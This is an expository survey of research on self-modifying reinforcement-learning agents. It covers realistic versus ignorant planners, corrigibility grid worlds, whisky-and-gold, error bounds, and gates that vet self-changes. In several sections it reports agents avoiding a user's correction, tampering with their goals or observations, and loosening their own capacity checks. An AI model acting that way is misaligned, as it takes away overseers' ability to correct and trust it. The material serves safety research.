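The theorem concerns modifications that have no direct effect on reward. In practice, damage usually comes with an action that has other effects, so the ignorant agent is no longer indifferent. Suppose the damaging action in the prize example gives a reward of b instead of 1. The ignorant agent values it at 9 + b and staying intact at 9, so it prefers the damaging action for any positive b. The action is actually worth 5 + b, so it is the better choice only if b is more than 4. If the action slightly reduced reward instead, the ignorant agent would avoid it, but only because of that reduction.

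### Realistic agents make only harmless changes

A realistic agent refuses the chess program's switch, but it can modify itself many times. Each new policy chooses the next one, so a series of small changes might still lead to a bad policy. Theorem 16 rules this out if the agent's first policy, π₁, is optimal by the realistic value function. Whatever policy the agent has later, each action it takes is worth as much by the original model and goals as the action π₁ would have taken.

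The proof is by induction:

1. The first action comes from π₁, so it is optimal by the original goals.
2. Suppose that the action at some later step, (w, p), is also optimal, but that the policy p would respond badly to an observation that might come next.
3. The agent could have taken (w, π₁) instead. The worldly part is the same, so by modification independence every observation is just as likely.
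4. After that one observation π₁ would do better than p, and after any other it would do at least as well. The action (w, π₁) is therefore worth more than (w, p), so (w, p) was not optimal after all.
5. The policy p must therefore respond optimally to whatever comes next, and the argument can start again from there.

For example, suppose p would do 2 units worse than π₁ after an observation that has probability 0.1, and equally well otherwise. With γ = 0.9, naming p lowers the expected value by 0.9 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.18. An agent that calculates exactly will notice even this small loss, but Tětek and colleagues found that the theorem's reassurance does not hold for agents that optimize imperfectly.

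The theorem doesn't rule out all modifications. A realistic agent might change how it chooses between equally good actions, or halve its utility function, since halving doesn't change which policies are best. It might also adopt a policy that prescribes bad actions in situations the agent will never reach. For example, a robot that never enters the basement could adopt a policy of wrecking the boiler there.

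The situations the agent expects to reach depend on its own model. If a robot's model wrongly assigns a fire alarm a probability of 0, the robot calculates that it loses nothing by adopting a policy that ignores alarms.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* calls it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well, because the realistic value function is their measure of performance written recursively. The theorem's contribution is to show that the policies the agent adopts later will perform equally well. By comparison, Hibbard's Proposition 4 in *Model-based Utility Functions* would hold even for ignorant agents, because Hibbard lets an agent modify itself only for a strict gain.

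A realistic agent can still interfere with its observations. The chess program won't replace its utility function, but the theorem doesn't rule out that it will rewrite the chessboard software to show a win after every move. A companion paper, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), addresses this problem. In its model, the reward the agent should receive passes through a "self-delusion" function, much like Ring and Orseau's delusion box, before the agent observes it. The agent can alter this function through its actions without changing its own goals or policy.

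### Which learning algorithms meet the conditions

According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the argument for preserving goals applies only to an agent that models its environment, evaluates the future by its current utility function, and can predict how modifications will affect its policy. The utility function must also not reward modifications for their own sake.

Many learning algorithms don't meet these conditions. Model-free algorithms learn the values of actions directly from rewards, so they have no forecast of the future to evaluate. The review adds that Q-learning does not predict changes to its policy, and that a utility function learned from people might favor modifications.

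Q-learning's difficulty comes from its update rule. After each action, it moves its estimate toward the reward it received plus the value of the best action now available. SARSA instead uses the value of the action the agent takes next. Suppose both algorithms have correct values for picking left or right after each signal in the prize example, and both try the damaging action many times, with repairs in between. After the damage, the best pick is always worth 9, so Q-learning values the damaging action at 1 + 9 = 10. The damaged agent's picks are worth 5 on average, so SARSA's estimate averages 1 + 5 = 6.

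These are the naive and sophisticated values, which the two algorithms reach here without planning. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, suggest more cautiously that some variants of SARSA may naturally take changes of policy into account, while Q-learning may ignore them. But SARSA can learn how bad the damage is only after it happens, and only if its table of estimates survives.

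### Damage to the model as a change of policy

The 2016 theorems cover changes to the policy and the utility function but keep the predictive model fixed, so they don't seem to cover an accident that damages the model. The paper doesn't extend its equations to this case, though the extension is small.

Let ρ′ be the model that the agent will have after the damage. Together with its goals, its method of planning and its way of breaking ties, ρ′ determines what the agent will do after every history. This rule is a policy, so it can have a name, p′. The action that causes the damage is then (w, p′), and its realistic value is

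Q(h, (w, p′)) = Σₒ ρ(o | h, w) · [ u(hao) + γ Q(hao, p′(hao)) ]

The damaged model affects this value only through p′, which selects the later actions. The original model ρ still predicts their results. In the prize example, p′ is the policy "always pick left". The formula therefore gives the damage its true value of 6.

This description leaves out the damaged agent's certainty that the prize is on the left. The omission doesn't matter because a realistic planner never uses its later self's beliefs to score anything. If the certainty would affect what the agent does, for example by making it refuse a repair, p′ already includes the refusal.

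For the same reason, a planner gains nothing by making its later self more optimistic, as Everitt and colleagues point out in their 2019 paper. They also apply this reasoning to memory. A later memory can affect reward only through the agent's later actions, so the planner's only reason to interfere with it is to make it more informative.

This argument also applies to ignorant agents, so they have no reason to seek false beliefs. But it doesn't show that they have any reason to avoid damage to their beliefs, and they still accept such damage in exchange for any small benefit.

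The argument treats the agent as a single system, but some real systems have one part that predicts the world and another that searches for policies with high predicted reward. Everitt and colleagues note that the search can exploit prediction errors and find policies that work only in the model. They consider this less dangerous than the other failures because it usually makes the whole system ineffective.

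### When the damage comes with the action

Theorem 16 doesn't fully apply to accidents, even after this translation. The third step of its proof requires that the agent can take the same worldly action while keeping its old policy. The agent in the prize example can't do this, because collecting the payment damages its model. If the payment is 5, the realistic agent rightly accepts the damage, but afterwards it ignores a signal that π₁ would have followed. The realistic value function still gives correct values in such cases, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent's later actions will be good.

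The translation also requires the agent to know which policy the damage will produce. Everitt et al. (2016) wanted to replace this assumption with a general ability to learn what modifications do. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, took a step toward this by letting the environment corrupt the policy. At each step, the next policy is random, with probabilities that depend on the current policy, the action and the state of the world.

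Everitt and Hutter distinguish two ways to evaluate a policy π. In a corruption-aware forecast, the agent's policy is set to π now, but the environment can change it later. In a corruption-unaware forecast, the agent follows π forever. These correspond to realistic and ignorant planning, respectively, except that the agent can now be uncertain about the corruption.

Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the damaging action in the prize example corrupts its policy 10% of the time or 60% of the time. The average risk is 35%, and the action is worth 10 minus 4 times the risk, or 8.6. This is less than 9, so the aware agent refuses. If evidence raises the probability of the lower figure to 80%, the average risk falls to 20%, the action is worth 9.2, and the agent takes it. An unaware agent values the action at 10 in both cases.

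### When others react to the agent's internals

Modification independence is harder to do without. Everitt and colleagues later divided it into three assumptions about the agent's goals and described how the first two can fail:

- The goals are private, which means that they affect the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if others can inspect them and respond.
- The goals carry no information about what will happen in the world. Suppose a user resets a robot's goals to favor clearing paths whenever she hears that snow is coming. The robot might tamper with its goals so that she resets them and thereby reveals the forecast.
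- The goals concern the state of the world and not the goals themselves. Ring and Orseau's survival agent would violate this, because its utility depends on keeping its original code.

Parfit described a case in which others can observe the agent's internal state. As *Rational Irrationality* (2005) recounts it, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man hands over the gold in his safe. The man could take a drug that makes him completely irrational. Threats would then not influence him, so the robber would have nothing to gain by carrying them out.

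Suppose that handing over the gold is worth 4 to the man. If he takes the drug, the robber leaves with probability 0.9, which is worth 8, and otherwise the outcome is worth 0. The drug's expected value is 7.2, so the man should take it. Now suppose he could swallow a sugar pill instead, and the robber could tell that he was still rational. The worldly action is swallowing a pill in both cases, so a modification-independent model has to predict the same reaction from the robber. It can't represent the drug's advantage over the sugar pill.

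A planner can correct this by letting ρ depend on the next policy as well as on the worldly action. The realistic value function then gives the drug its value of 7.2. But the proof of Theorem 16 fails, because naming a different policy now changes which observations are likely. The best policy to adopt may be one that acts badly in every situation it reaches. Parfit (2001) similarly argues in *Bombs and coconuts, or rational irrationality* that it can be rational to acquire a disposition that it is irrational to act on.

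Newcomb's problem has the same structure. In the version that Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, use, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box worth 5. The closed box contains 10 or nothing. If the agent's policy is to take only the closed box with probability p, the predictor fills that box with probability p. The average reward is then

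p · 10p + (1 − p) · (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But a modification-independent model must assign the same probability q to the closed box being full, whatever policy the agent adopts. Taking one box is then worth 10q and taking both is worth 10q + 5, so the planner adopts a policy of taking both and earns 5.

Trial and error doesn't solve this. Bell and colleagues consider a learner that estimates the value of each action, keeps trying all of them and increasingly chooses the one with the highest estimate. They prove that it can only settle on a policy whose actions are best given that policy, which in this game means taking both boxes.

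They also describe a less artificial case, in which a self-driving car chooses at random each morning whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving looks better. Once the company makes every car careful, drivers learn that they can cut in front of these cars, and some of the advantage disappears.

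Changing goals can bring similar benefits. Miller and Yampolskiy argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* that an AI whose goals others can partly observe might change them to help it cooperate, bargain, make threats or resist blackmail. For example, a factory owner might pay an AI 5 to look after a machine only if she can see that it cares about the machine. If the work costs the AI 2, adopting this concern leaves it 3 better off by its old goals. They also suggest that AIs in highly competitive environments might even converge on nearly the same goals, whatever goals they began with.

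### Correction by the designers

The 2016 paper warns that if designers specify a realistic agent's first utility function badly and later want to change it, the agent will resist. An agent that allows such changes is called corrigible.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world in which a robot pushes objects into a goal area. Its user values each diamond there at +1 and each rock at −1. The robot starts with a mistaken reward function that favors rocks. If it passes the user, she corrects the function. The robot can also change the reward for either kind of object by stepping on certain squares.

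Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks, and the robot's initial function gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. The agents end up with these rewards per step:

| Agent | Behavior | Reward by its final function | Reward by the user's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learner | Makes everything worth +1 and collects it all | 3 | −1 |
| Realistic | Avoids the user and collects the rocks | 2 | −2 |
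| Ignorant | Lets the user correct it and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The realistic agent serves the user's wishes worst because it consistently pursues the wrong goal. The ignorant agent serves them best because it never considers that meeting the user will change what it does. For this reason, *AGI Safety Literature Review* lists ignorance among the ways to make an agent corrigible. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice of agent depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

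But an ignorant agent accepts correction only because it is indifferent, so a small disadvantage is enough to make it avoid correction. If meeting the user required a detour, the robot would lose some time and expect nothing in return, so it would go straight to the rocks. The same indifference lets it accept damage for a small reward.

### Learning values and exploring

"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" (2016) predicts similar trouble with agents that learn what to value. If learning replaces one utility function with another, a realistic agent will judge the replacement by its current one, so it will try to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns.

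Everitt and colleagues later described a way to avoid this by giving the agent a single fixed aim, to satisfy the reward function the user intends. The user's corrections then become evidence about that function. In the grid world, such an agent goes to the user as soon as possible if it trusts her, because it expects to learn which objects to collect.

This agent has no reason to falsify the evidence, but it might seek more of it in unwelcome ways, such as forcefully interrogating the user. The agent also relies on the designer's assumptions about how corrections relate to intentions, which it can't check against experience because it never observes the intended function directly. If the assumptions are wrong, it may dismiss a good correction as uninformative.

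Another method avoids specifying this relationship. The agent predicts the reward function the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as walking to her and staying there, and then maximizes that function. In the grid world, it would predict that she would have asked for diamonds, so it would collect them. However, the agent might ignore a correction the user actually makes if she would not have made it under the safe policy.

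The last caveat in the 2016 paper concerns exploration. A planner that starts with a wrong model may never try the actions that would reveal the mistake, so designers often make agents act at random some of the time. Suppose an agent takes a random action on 1% of its steps, and by its present estimates each one loses 0.5. The average loss is 0.005 per step, or a discounted total of 0.05 with γ = 0.9. A realistic agent could avoid this loss by adopting a policy that never explores. Its calculation already includes whatever it expects to learn, so by its present model the forced exploration is only a loss. Theorem 16 doesn't prevent the change, because it applies only when the first policy is already optimal, and a policy with forced exploration is not optimal by the agent's own model.

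## Planners that misjudge their own changes, 2017–2026

Theorem 16 covers an agent that optimizes exactly and, as Everitt and colleagues assumed, knows how each of its actions will affect it. No real machine meets either condition. An agent that doesn't know how an action will affect it has to learn this from experience, and one that does know may still slightly misjudge how much it will lose. Work since 2017 has dealt with both problems, and with whether a program could check a change before the agent makes it.

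### Whisky and gold

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) collects small games that test learning agents for unsafe behavior. In the whisky and gold game, the agent crosses a grid to reach a gold coin. If it drinks from a flask of whisky on the way, it gets a small reward, but its exploration rate rises, so it picks more of its later moves at random. The designers want the agent to learn to avoid the flask and reach the gold quickly and reliably.

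Drinking the whisky earns the agent 5 points. From then on, a random move replaces the agent's own choice 90% of the time. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) kept this figure in its smaller version of the game. Unlike in the 2016 model, the change comes through an ordinary action in the world, and the agent has to discover what the whisky does.

Suppose the whisky is worth 5 points, the gold is worth 50, and each move costs 1. The gold lies four squares past the whisky in a corridor with a wall behind the flask, and walking around the flask takes two extra moves. Counting from the whisky's square, an agent that drank and then went straight to the gold would get 5 + 50 − 4 = 51 points, while one that walked around the flask would get 50 − 6 = 44.

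But the agent can't go straight after drinking. If it always chooses to go forward, and a random move is equally likely to go either way, it moves forward with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The first square takes an average of 1/0.55 ≈ 1.8 moves. The next three take longer, at 3.3, 4.5 and 5.5 moves, because the agent can slip back. The total is about 15.2 moves, so drinking is worth 55 − 15.2 = 39.8.

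As in the prize example, Q-learning assumes the best later actions, so its estimate would settle at 51 and it would drink, however much experience it had. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds*, such learners treat going straight to the gold as the best policy even after drinking. SARSA learns from the agent's actual next action, so its estimate would approach 39.8 and it would learn to walk around the whisky. It would have to get drunk many times first, which is harmless in a game that restarts.

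Drinking the whisky can be the better choice. If the gold were three squares past the whisky instead of four, the drunk agent would need about 9.6 moves to reach it, and drinking would be worth 45.4, compared with 45 for walking around. A small grid can therefore make the whisky too harmless for a useful test. The 2021 version shrank the grid from 6 by 3 squares to 4 by 2 to make training easier, and its designers compensated by biasing the random moves away from the gold.

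*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* also moves the fault from the agent to the environment. In the original game, the whisky changes a setting inside the agent, while in the paper's version the environment mixes random moves into whatever policy the agent supplies. A learner's conclusion can then depend on which action it records. Q-learning still arrives at 51 if it records the move its body made. If it records the move it chose, it finds that "forward" works only 55% of the time after a drink and arrives at the correct 39.8. AIXI's record of its own commands hides damage to its computer in the same way.

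*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes the game in a set of gridworlds for language models. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes the grid to the agent in words but calls the whisky an "item" worth 5 points and doesn't mention random moves. An agent that has read about people could guess what whisky does to judgment, but it has to try an "item" to learn its effect. The paper also recreates the dangers of its five games in office tasks, such as migrating a database or handling support tickets.

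In all of these versions, the whisky disturbs only the agent's moves. The agent's goals and knowledge of the grid stay intact, so the game can't show whether an agent would notice damage to the model it uses to judge that damage.

### How small errors grow

In 2020, Tětek and colleagues asked how much an agent can lose if it can rewrite itself freely but falls slightly short of perfect rationality. They kept the 2016 model, so the most utility an agent can have ahead of it is 1/(1 − γ). They defined four kinds of imperfect agent:

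- An ε-optimizer takes actions whose value is at most ε below the best available.
- An ε-misaligned agent optimizes exactly, but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step.
- An ε-ignorant agent optimizes exactly, but the probability its model gives to any set of next observations is wrong by up to ε. This has nothing to do with the ignorant agents of 2016, which plan by naive recursion.
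- An impatient agent optimizes exactly, but its discount factor γ is lower than the correct one, γ*.

For each kind they proved an upper bound on the loss. They measured the loss from the step the agent has reached, without discounting it back to the start.

| Agent | Upper bound on the loss | With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| ε-optimizer at step t | the smaller of ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1, rising to 10 |
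| ε-misaligned | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 |
| ε-ignorant | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 |
| Impatient | about (2γ*^k − 1)/(1 − γ*), where k = −1/log₂ γ | 87 out of 100 if γ* = 0.99 |

They also proved lower bounds on the worst-case loss by constructing example agents. The worst ε-optimizer loses at least γ times the upper bound, the worst misaligned agent loses exactly the upper bound, and the worst ignorant agent loses at least half of it.

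In the misaligned case, one action is really worth 1 per step and another 0.98, but the agent's utility function gives both 0.99. The agent may choose the worse one every time, losing 0.02 per step, or 0.2 in total with a discount factor of 0.9. In the ignorant case, a machine earns 1 per step until it fails. It never fails under careful operation, but has a 2% chance of failing at each step under careless operation. A model that puts both risks at 1% is wrong by only 0.01, but an agent that uses it may choose carelessness. Its true expected total, including the present step, is then 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.98), or about 8.5, instead of 10.

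Both bounds rely on a lemma that an agent whose estimates of value are wrong by at most x can lose at most 2x by acting on them. In the prize example with a 30% risk of damage, the damaging action is worth 10 − 4 × 0.3 = 8.8 and staying intact is worth 9. An agent whose estimates can be wrong by 0.1 might value both at 8.9 and choose the damaging action, losing 0.2.

Impatience causes the largest loss of the four in these figures. Suppose one plan brings a utility of 1 at each of the first seven steps and nothing afterwards, while another brings nothing for those seven steps and 1 at every later step. With γ = 0.9 the plans are worth 5.2 and 4.8, so the agent takes the first. With γ* = 0.99 they are worth 6.8 and 93.2.

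These losses can be large, but they don't grow as the agent modifies itself. A misaligned, ignorant or impatient agent still optimizes exactly, so Theorem 16 holds by the agent's own wrong standard, and each later policy is as good by that standard as the first. This is true only while the agent's errors stay the same, and an accident that damages its predictive model changes them.

With an ε-optimizer, by contrast, each policy can choose a slightly worse successor. If γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the first policy may choose a successor that falls 0.0111 short of the best, because the loss comes one step later and discounting reduces it to 0.01. That successor may choose one that falls 0.0123 short. The permitted loss grows by a factor of 1/0.9 at every step.

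Tětek and colleagues construct a chain of policies, each specifying the next, that does almost exactly this. With the figures above, the first 66 policies take an action with a utility of 1, and all later ones take an action with a utility of 0. By the first policy's calculation, this is only 0.0096 worse than always taking the action with a utility of 1.

| Step | Upper bound on the loss | Loss in the chain |
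|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 34 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 1.75 | 1.67 |
| 60 | 5.01 | 4.78 |
| 67 | 10 | 10 |

At step 67 the agent has lost all the value it could still lose. This happens sooner with heavier discounting. With the same ε, the bound reaches its maximum at step 9 if γ = 0.5 and at step 918 if γ = 0.99. A higher γ delays this loss but gives errors in the model more time to matter. At γ = 0.99, the bound for an ignorant agent with ε = 0.01 is 99.5 out of a possible 100. The bounds for different imperfections add up, so changing the discount factor improves the overall guarantee for some agents.

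The bound for an ε-optimizer applies to the agent's loss averaged over what it might observe, and the loss after a single unlucky observation can be far larger. Suppose one observation has probability 0.001 and the agent adopts a policy that earns nothing after it. If the observation comes at the first step, the agent loses 0.9 × 10 = 9, but the expected loss is 0.009, which is within its tolerance. When ε = 0, the bound reduces to Theorem 16, except that the agent can still make mistakes after events with probability 0.

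Returning to the original policy would undo much of this harm. At step 60, the chain loses 4.78 if it continues, but only 0.0096 if it starts again from the original policy. More generally, Tětek and colleagues prove that returning to the original policy loses at most ε wherever that policy is still within ε of the best, and may gain much more.

An agent that can't modify itself could also follow a fixed policy that behaves well for 66 steps and then stops doing so, with exactly the same loss. The claim that self-modification makes things worse therefore depends on assuming that the unmodified agent stays within ε of the best at every history it reaches, for example because it plans afresh at each step. An agent that can rewrite itself may drop the planning that kept it to this standard.

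Whether the decay matters depends on why the agent discounts. If its designers care about later utility as little as γ implies, they lose less than 0.01 over the whole chain. Tětek and colleagues are more concerned with designers who care about the distant future but discount because planning that far ahead takes too much computation. They don't claim that typical agents would decay this fast. Their model allows any rewrite at any time, gives the designers no way to correct the agent, and limits the size of errors without specifying how likely each size is. They also leave open whether an agent that knew how error-prone it was would be more reluctant to modify itself, since its reasoning about its errors could contain the same errors.

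### Improvements that destroy the ability to learn

An agent can also harm itself through changes that each improve its results. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, studied changes that leave an agent unable to learn reliably from its data. The paper first circulated in 2025 as *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*. It divides a learning agent into five parts that the agent might change:

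- its representation, meaning the set of hypotheses it chooses from;
- its architecture, such as whether a separate component checks its plans;
- its learning algorithm, which uses data to pick a hypothesis;
- its substrate, the computing system that runs it;
- its metacognitive rule, which decides what changes to consider and accept.

The main theorem concerns the capacity of the hypotheses, measured by their VC dimension. This is the largest number of examples that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "yes if x is at least k" have a VC dimension of 1. They can label any one number yes or no, but given two numbers, they can't label the smaller yes and the larger no.

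A set of hypotheses is learnable if a fixed number of examples is enough for the agent to get close to the best hypothesis in the set with high probability, whatever process generates the examples. Wang and colleagues show that an agent that rewrites its representation keeps this guarantee if and only if the set of all hypotheses it could ever reach has a finite VC dimension.

Limiting the hypotheses that an agent considers at any one time doesn't guarantee that it will generalize. Suppose an agent always holds exactly one hypothesis but can replace it with any other after seeing the data. A single hypothesis has a VC dimension of 0, because it labels each example in only one way. But the agent can fit any labels by switching hypotheses, so a good fit gives no assurance that it will label new examples correctly.

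A robot might learn from ten labeled examples which positions along a track are safe. It calls a position safe where a polynomial is positive. A polynomial of degree d can change sign up to d times, so each increase in degree lets the robot fit its examples at least as well as before. At degree 9, it can fit any labels on the ten positions. If the labels came from coin tosses, it would still get all ten right, but it would be right only half the time on new positions.

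A utility function that rewards a good fit would approve each of these changes. Wang and colleagues prove that the changes can continue without end if the utility function also rewards capacity, and if a change that raises capacity without worsening the fit is always available. Without the reward for capacity, capacity can still grow past any limit unless something stops it, but the proof doesn't show that it must.

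The rule for accepting the changes is also short-sighted, because it tests only for an immediate gain in utility. As the prize example showed, a sophisticated planner includes what it could learn later in the value of staying as it is. The conflict between utility and learning therefore arises because utility is calculated too narrowly, although a planner can count the loss of future learning only if its model predicts that loss.

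Wang and colleagues propose two tests for each change, which they call the Two-Gate policy. The new hypothesis must beat the old one on separate validation data by a set margin, and the new set of hypotheses must fit inside a larger set, fixed in advance, whose capacity suits the amount of data. If measured error rates can be off by up to 0.02 and the agent wants a real improvement of at least 0.01, it can replace a hypothesis with a measured error of 0.30 only with one that measures 0.25 or less. The old hypothesis then has a true error of at least 0.28, and the new one has a true error of at most 0.27. If the true error starts at 0.30 and can't go below 0.10, the agent can accept at most 20 such changes.

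The capacity limit makes the figure of 0.02 trustworthy. Ignoring constants, measured error can differ from true error by about the square root of K/n, where K is the capacity and n is the number of validation examples. With 10,000 examples, the gap is about 0.03 at a capacity of 10 and about 0.3 at a capacity of 1,000. However, the agent must not be able to rewrite the tests, because it may find that loosening the capacity limit raises its utility. Adding another test to protect the first would not remove the problem, since that test would also need protection.

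A change can be harmful without adding capacity. For example, an agent that moved to a machine with a fixed, finite memory could lose the ability to learn the rule "yes if x is at least k", because k has infinitely many possible values and the machine can be in only finitely many states. Changing the learning algorithm can't fix a representation with unlimited capacity, but it does no harm to one with limited capacity as long as the agent still picks the hypothesis that best fits its data.

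The theorems assume that examples arrive independently from one unchanging source, so they don't directly apply to a planner whose actions affect what it sees next. Learning can also succeed without the guarantee. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, modern neural networks often generalize well at capacities where worst-case bounds are uninformative.

A follow-up by the same authors, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), applies the idea to correction by people. An agent might change its learning rule so that human feedback has less and less effect, while it keeps performing well and running its updates. The authors call the ability to keep learning from corrections teachability, and suggest testing it by giving an agent a fixed batch of corrections and measuring how much its behavior changes. Their list of five changeable parts here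 includes memory and the source of reward instead of architecture and substrate.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a small simulated classifier. One copy stopped training at a set limit, and another trained for more than twice that amount. Accuracy barely differed, at 91.7% and 91.5%, but the gap between test error and training error rose from 0.030 to 0.058. When both copies then received the same corrections, the first improved by 0.50 percentage points and the second by 0.44. Both improvements had a spread of more than 0.3 points, so the experiment, which they describe as a toy, is weak evidence.

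### What a program can check in advance

Many self-improving systems use an automatic check, such as a set of tests, to accept or reject each proposed change. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Self-Improvement Problem* whether such a check, which they call a gate, could ever be completely reliable.

In one formal model, agents are programs. A gate takes the present program and a proposed replacement, and must always finish by outputting 1 to accept the replacement or 0 to reject it. A program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. The gate is sound if it accepts only improvements and complete if it accepts all of them. Theorem 1 states that no gate is both sound and complete.

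To see why, let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. Let q be a program that runs the gate on the pair (p, q), then outputs 0 if the gate accepts q and 1 if the gate rejects it. If the gate accepts q, then q is no improvement on p, and if the gate rejects q, then q is an improvement, so the gate is wrong either way.

The argument needs a program q that can refer to its own code, which Kleene's recursion theorem supplies. For any number e, let f(e) be the program that runs the gate on (p, e) and then does the opposite. Computing f only requires inserting e into a template, so f always returns a program. By Kleene's theorem, any such f has some e for which programs e and f(e) behave identically. If q is that e, then q behaves like a program that runs the gate on (p, q) and does the opposite.

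The proof works for many other scores, including expected reward in some environment. The score must depend only on how a program behaves, and at least two behaviors must score differently. The gate must also handle every pair of programs, with no limit on how long they run. Moser and colleagues say Theorem 1 is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, a classic result that no program can decide every case of a nontrivial question about what programs do. Their version adds an explicit example of a program that defeats a given gate.

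Theorem 2 also rules out a program that always returns an improvement from a list of proposals when the list contains one, although this might seem easier than judging proposals. The result holds even if the searcher can read the code of the program that generates the list. The list can begin with a program that runs the searcher, outputs 0 if the searcher picks it and outputs 1 otherwise. Every other entry is the old program. If the searcher picks the first entry, it has picked a program that is no better than the old one. If it picks anything else, or nothing, it has missed the only improvement.

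Making a gate's decisions random does not get around Theorem 1. If a gate flips coins but always finishes and is right at least two thirds of the time on every pair, an ordinary program can try every sequence of coin flips and return the more likely answer. That program would be a perfect gate, which Theorem 1 rules out. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder to write the program that defeats it, but that program still exists. The theorems don't cover a gate that relies on a person's decision, because a person is not a program that is certain to finish.

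These results rule out only an automatic procedure that is right about every change to every program. A planner needs only to choose well among the changes it is considering, and it can refuse any change it can't verify, though it will then miss some good ones. It could avoid every bad change by rejecting all changes, or catch every good one by accepting them all. Between these extremes, a gate can accept only changes that come with a proof of improvement, as a Gödel machine does. Such a gate accepts no bad changes if its axioms are sound, but Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many real improvements. To prove an improvement, it must prove that the old program scores 0. Some programs score 0 only because they run forever, and no fixed set of axioms can prove this for all of them.

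A searcher can check every proposal if the number of proposals and the time spent on each are limited. In Theorem 3, a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps, and the searcher considers a fixed number of proposals and allows a fixed time to generate each. It can then run them all and return one that beats the present program, if there is one. The self-defeating program no longer works because it runs the searcher inside itself, which takes more than T steps, so it scores 0.

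The guarantee covers only the limited score, and a series of approved changes can raise that score while real performance falls. Moser and colleagues prove this with programs that trade slow successes for fast ones. With six tasks and a time limit, the series runs as follows:

| Program | Tasks solved in time | Tasks solved too slowly | All tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 6 |
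| After one change | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| After two changes | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After three changes | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The gate accepts every change because the score rises from 0 to 3. No program in the series tries to deceive it. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional tests with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss in performance. They don't know how fast performance could fall if the program that proposes changes adapted to the schedule of these tests.

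This decline occurs even though the gate calculates its score exactly at every step, whereas the slow decay in Tětek and colleagues' chain requires calculation errors. The gate goes wrong because its score excludes everything that happens after the time limit, much as an impatient agent neglects later rewards.

The exhaustive check also works for agents that act in an environment. It requires finitely many actions and observations, a last step, a time limit on each choice, a default action if the agent runs out of time, and known probabilities and rewards that are all rational numbers. The gate then follows a program through every possible history and averages the rewards. With two possible observations at each step, there are 1,024 histories for ten steps and about 10⁶⁰ for 200.

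For agents this limited, the gate makes the same comparison as a sophisticated planner, so it would reject the damage in the prize example.

The requirement about fractions matters because no program can always decide whether two numbers are equal if it can only compute them to more and more decimal places. If the probabilities or rewards are such numbers, a gate might never finish comparing two programs with equal value. It can avoid this by computing both values to a fixed precision and accepting a change only when the new program's value is higher by more than the possible error.

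## Agents that learn to predict their own actions, 2018–2026

A gate can run a program through every possible history only if the program and its world are small. In a larger world, a planner can instead learn to predict its later actions from its earlier ones. Hibbard's self-modeling agent learned how much utility tends to follow each action. Later designs predict the agent's actions and use its predictive model to work out the results.

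### Why an agent can't hold a complete model of itself

An agent is part of the world, so a model of the world in every detail would have to include an equally detailed model of the agent. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent. For example, if a robot has 1,000 bits of memory, an exact record of that memory generally takes all 1,000 bits, leaving no room to describe the robot's body or surroundings.

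A compact description avoids the problem of size. A program can contain its own source code, which, together with the laws of physics, may determine everything the agent will do. But working out what the description implies may take longer than the agent has to act. Demski and Garrabrant call the resulting doubt logical uncertainty. An agent can be certain which world it lives in but uncertain about most of what follows from that, including its own next decision.

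A prediction can also change the thing it predicts, a difficulty that more memory and speed wouldn't remove. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping an unfinished road when the builders will see the map and build something that contradicts it, so every possible map is false. Similarly, no forecast of an agent's next action can be accurate if the agent reads it and does the opposite.

A real agent must therefore use a rough self-model. Before a trip to a new city, for example, a driver plans her route but not her individual steps, and trusts herself to work those out later. But with a rough self-model, the process that produces the agent's history may not be among its hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant note that the agent's probabilities may then swing back and forth forever, or fail to match how often things happen.

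### The five-and-ten problem

Even a correct prediction of its own action can mislead an agent. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. The agent is a program A, and the world is a program U that outputs whatever amount A takes. Each program has access to the other's code. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form

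if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y

where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of a statement in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

If the agent searches long enough, it takes the $5, even though taking the $10 would bring $10. To see why, let φ be the statement "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

1. Suppose that a proof of φ exists and the agent finds it. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the $5.
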